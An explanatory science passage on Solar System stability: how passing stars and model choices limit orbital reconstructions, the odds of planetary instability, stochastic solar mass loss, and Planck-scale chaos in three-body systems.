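About 18 stars pass within one parsec (3.3 light-years) of the Sun every million years, nearly all of them too far away to affect the planets much. In 2024 Nathan Kaib and Sean Raymond suggested that these passing stars nevertheless limit reconstructions of the Earth's orbit beyond about 50 million years. This mattered to geologists because a sudden warming 56 million years ago may have started when the Earth's eccentricity was high.

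Zeebe and Hernandez tested the suggestion with 384 runs, each with its own random series of passing stars. They compared the Earth's eccentricity in each run with that in a run without stars, and noted when the difference permanently exceeded about a tenth of the average eccentricity. In 383 runs, this happened more than 56 million years ago. In the other run, a star came within 700 times the Earth–Sun distance, and astronomers have found no evidence of such a close passage.

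Zeebe and Hernandez trace the disagreement to Kaib and Raymond's simpler model, which left out the effects of the Moon and the Sun's flattened shape. Including these two effects makes the calculated orbits more stable over this period. When Zeebe and Hernandez left them out, the horizon shortened substantially, with or without passing stars. The model error therefore had a larger effect than the passing stars.

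Stars matter more for the odds of disaster over billions of years, because a very close passage becomes more likely with time. A star does no harm by pulling the Sun and planets along together, so the damage depends on how much the push varies across the Solar System. Kaib and Raymond (2025), in *The Influence of Passing Field Stars on the Solar System's Dynamical Future*, measure this variation by

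2GM/(vb²),

where G is the gravitational constant, M the star's mass, v its speed and b the distance at which it would pass if it moved in a straight line. Halving the distance therefore makes the effect four times as strong.

Researchers first simulated the next 5 billion years 2,000 times, 1,000 times with realistic passing stars and 1,000 times with stars a thousand times lighter. Five runs in the first set and one in the second lost planets, too few for a reliable comparison. The researchers then examined stellar passages so strong that only 5 percent of the realistic runs contained one. A star with 0.3 times the Sun's mass, moving at 47 kilometres per second, would have this strong an effect if it passed within about 160 times the Earth–Sun distance. In 2,000 further runs, each with one such passage, 11.3 percent lost at least one planet. Multiplying this by 5 percent gives a 0.56 percent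 chance that a passing star will destabilize the planets.

Passing stars raise the total risk of an instability by 50 to 80 percent. The Earth has about a 0.2 percent chance of hitting another planet or leaving the Solar System, and Pluto has a 3.9 percent chance of being lost. The risk from stars is spread fairly evenly over time, while the risk from Mercury's own chaos is concentrated towards the end. A passing star is therefore the more likely cause of an instability for the next 4 to 4.5 billion years.

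Part of the danger comes from Uranus and Neptune being close to a resonance. Neptune takes 1.96 times as long as Uranus to orbit the Sun, and the resonance is at exactly 2. Of the runs in which a star pushed the ratio to about 2.00, 58 percent lost a planet. When the ratio changed by the same amount in the other direction, to 1.92, only 4 percent did.

The baseline in these simulations is less convincing. The runs with very light stars lost planets in 0.1 percent of cases, but should have lost them in about 1 percent. Kaib and Raymond suspect that their method makes Mercury too stable. Their estimate for stars seems sounder, because a set of runs with strong stellar passages lost about as many planets when they repeated it with another method.

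### Random kicks from the dying Sun

Noise could become dominant when the Sun dies and sheds almost half its mass. If the loss is smooth, the giant planets' orbits will become nearly twice as wide and remain stable. But Batygin, Fuller and Adams (2026) argue in *Terminal instability of the Solar System triggered by stochastic solar mass loss* that the gas will leave in separate lumps, each kicking the Sun in a random direction. They infer this from the motion of white dwarfs, the small remnants of dead stars, which seem to have received a push of about 0.75 kilometres per second as they formed.

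If each lump has a ten-thousandth of the Sun's mass, the Sun receives about 4,600 kicks, typically of 7 metres per second. In these simulations, 40 percent of the giant-planet systems broke up or scattered violently before the white dwarf formed, and about 90 percent did so within another 3 billion years. The estimated lifetime of the outer Solar System falls from 10¹⁸ years to roughly a billion years after the Sun's death.

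The result depends on the size of the lumps. For the same total loss, lumps a hundred times smaller give a hundred times as many kicks, each a hundred times weaker. Random kicks add up as the square root of their number, so their combined effect is only ten times weaker. With lumps smaller than about three ten-millionths of the Sun's mass, at most about 2 percent of the systems became unstable. Astronomers have not measured the lumps well enough to settle the question.

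### Three bodies and the Planck length

Three bodies of similar mass can be much more chaotic than the planets. In *Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems and their irreversibility to the Planck length*, Boekholt, Portegies Zwart and Valtonen (2020) measured how much precision it takes to retrace their motion. They started three equal masses at rest in 1,212 arrangements, calculated the motion until one body escaped, and then ran each calculation backwards. Newton's laws work both forwards and backwards in time, so an accurate calculation should return to the start.

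At roughly the precision of an ordinary computer, about half the runs failed to return. Boekholt and colleagues then repeated the calculations with numerical errors as small as 10⁻⁷⁰. The share of runs that failed dropped by only about half for every ten extra digits. The least and most accurate calculations still gave much the same distribution of times before one body escaped, so the failures did not distort the statistics.

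Boekholt and colleagues applied the result to three black holes, each a million times as massive as the Sun, starting at rest about a parsec apart. About 5 percent of the runs would still fail to return to their starting point at an accuracy of one part in 10⁵¹, which is roughly one Planck length in a parsec. The Planck length, 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres, is the scale at which physicists expect quantum effects and gravity to become equally important. Boekholt and colleagues call such systems "fundamentally unpredictable".

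This result shows that for some systems, a starting state specified only to the Planck length is not enough to determine the outcome. Newton's laws are still deterministic, because each exact state in the equations has one past and one future, and Boekholt and colleagues note that infinite accuracy would make every run reversible. Three-body calculations cannot settle whether positions in nature are defined more finely than the Planck length.

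*On the inherent self-excited macroscopic randomness of chaotic three-body system* (2014) goes further, arguing that positions are inherently random below the Planck length, so chaotic three-body motion must be random too. The conclusion follows if the premise is correct, but no tested theory describes positions at that scale. Even if the premise is correct, chaos would only magnify randomness that came from elsewhere, as in the doubling map.

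The same argument applies to the Earth. An error of one Planck length, growing tenfold every 10 million years, would become as large as the Earth's orbit in about 460 million years. But asteroids ruin the forecast about 400 million years earlier. Stars and gas around real black holes would also disturb them by far more than a Planck length.

Not all three-body systems are this sensitive. *Isles of regularity in a sea of chaos* (2024) reports 102,400 runs in which neighbouring starting states differed by only 1/320 of a Planck length. Even these runs included regular regions as well as chaotic ones. A disturbance that small can change the outcome in a chaotic region, but not in a regular one.
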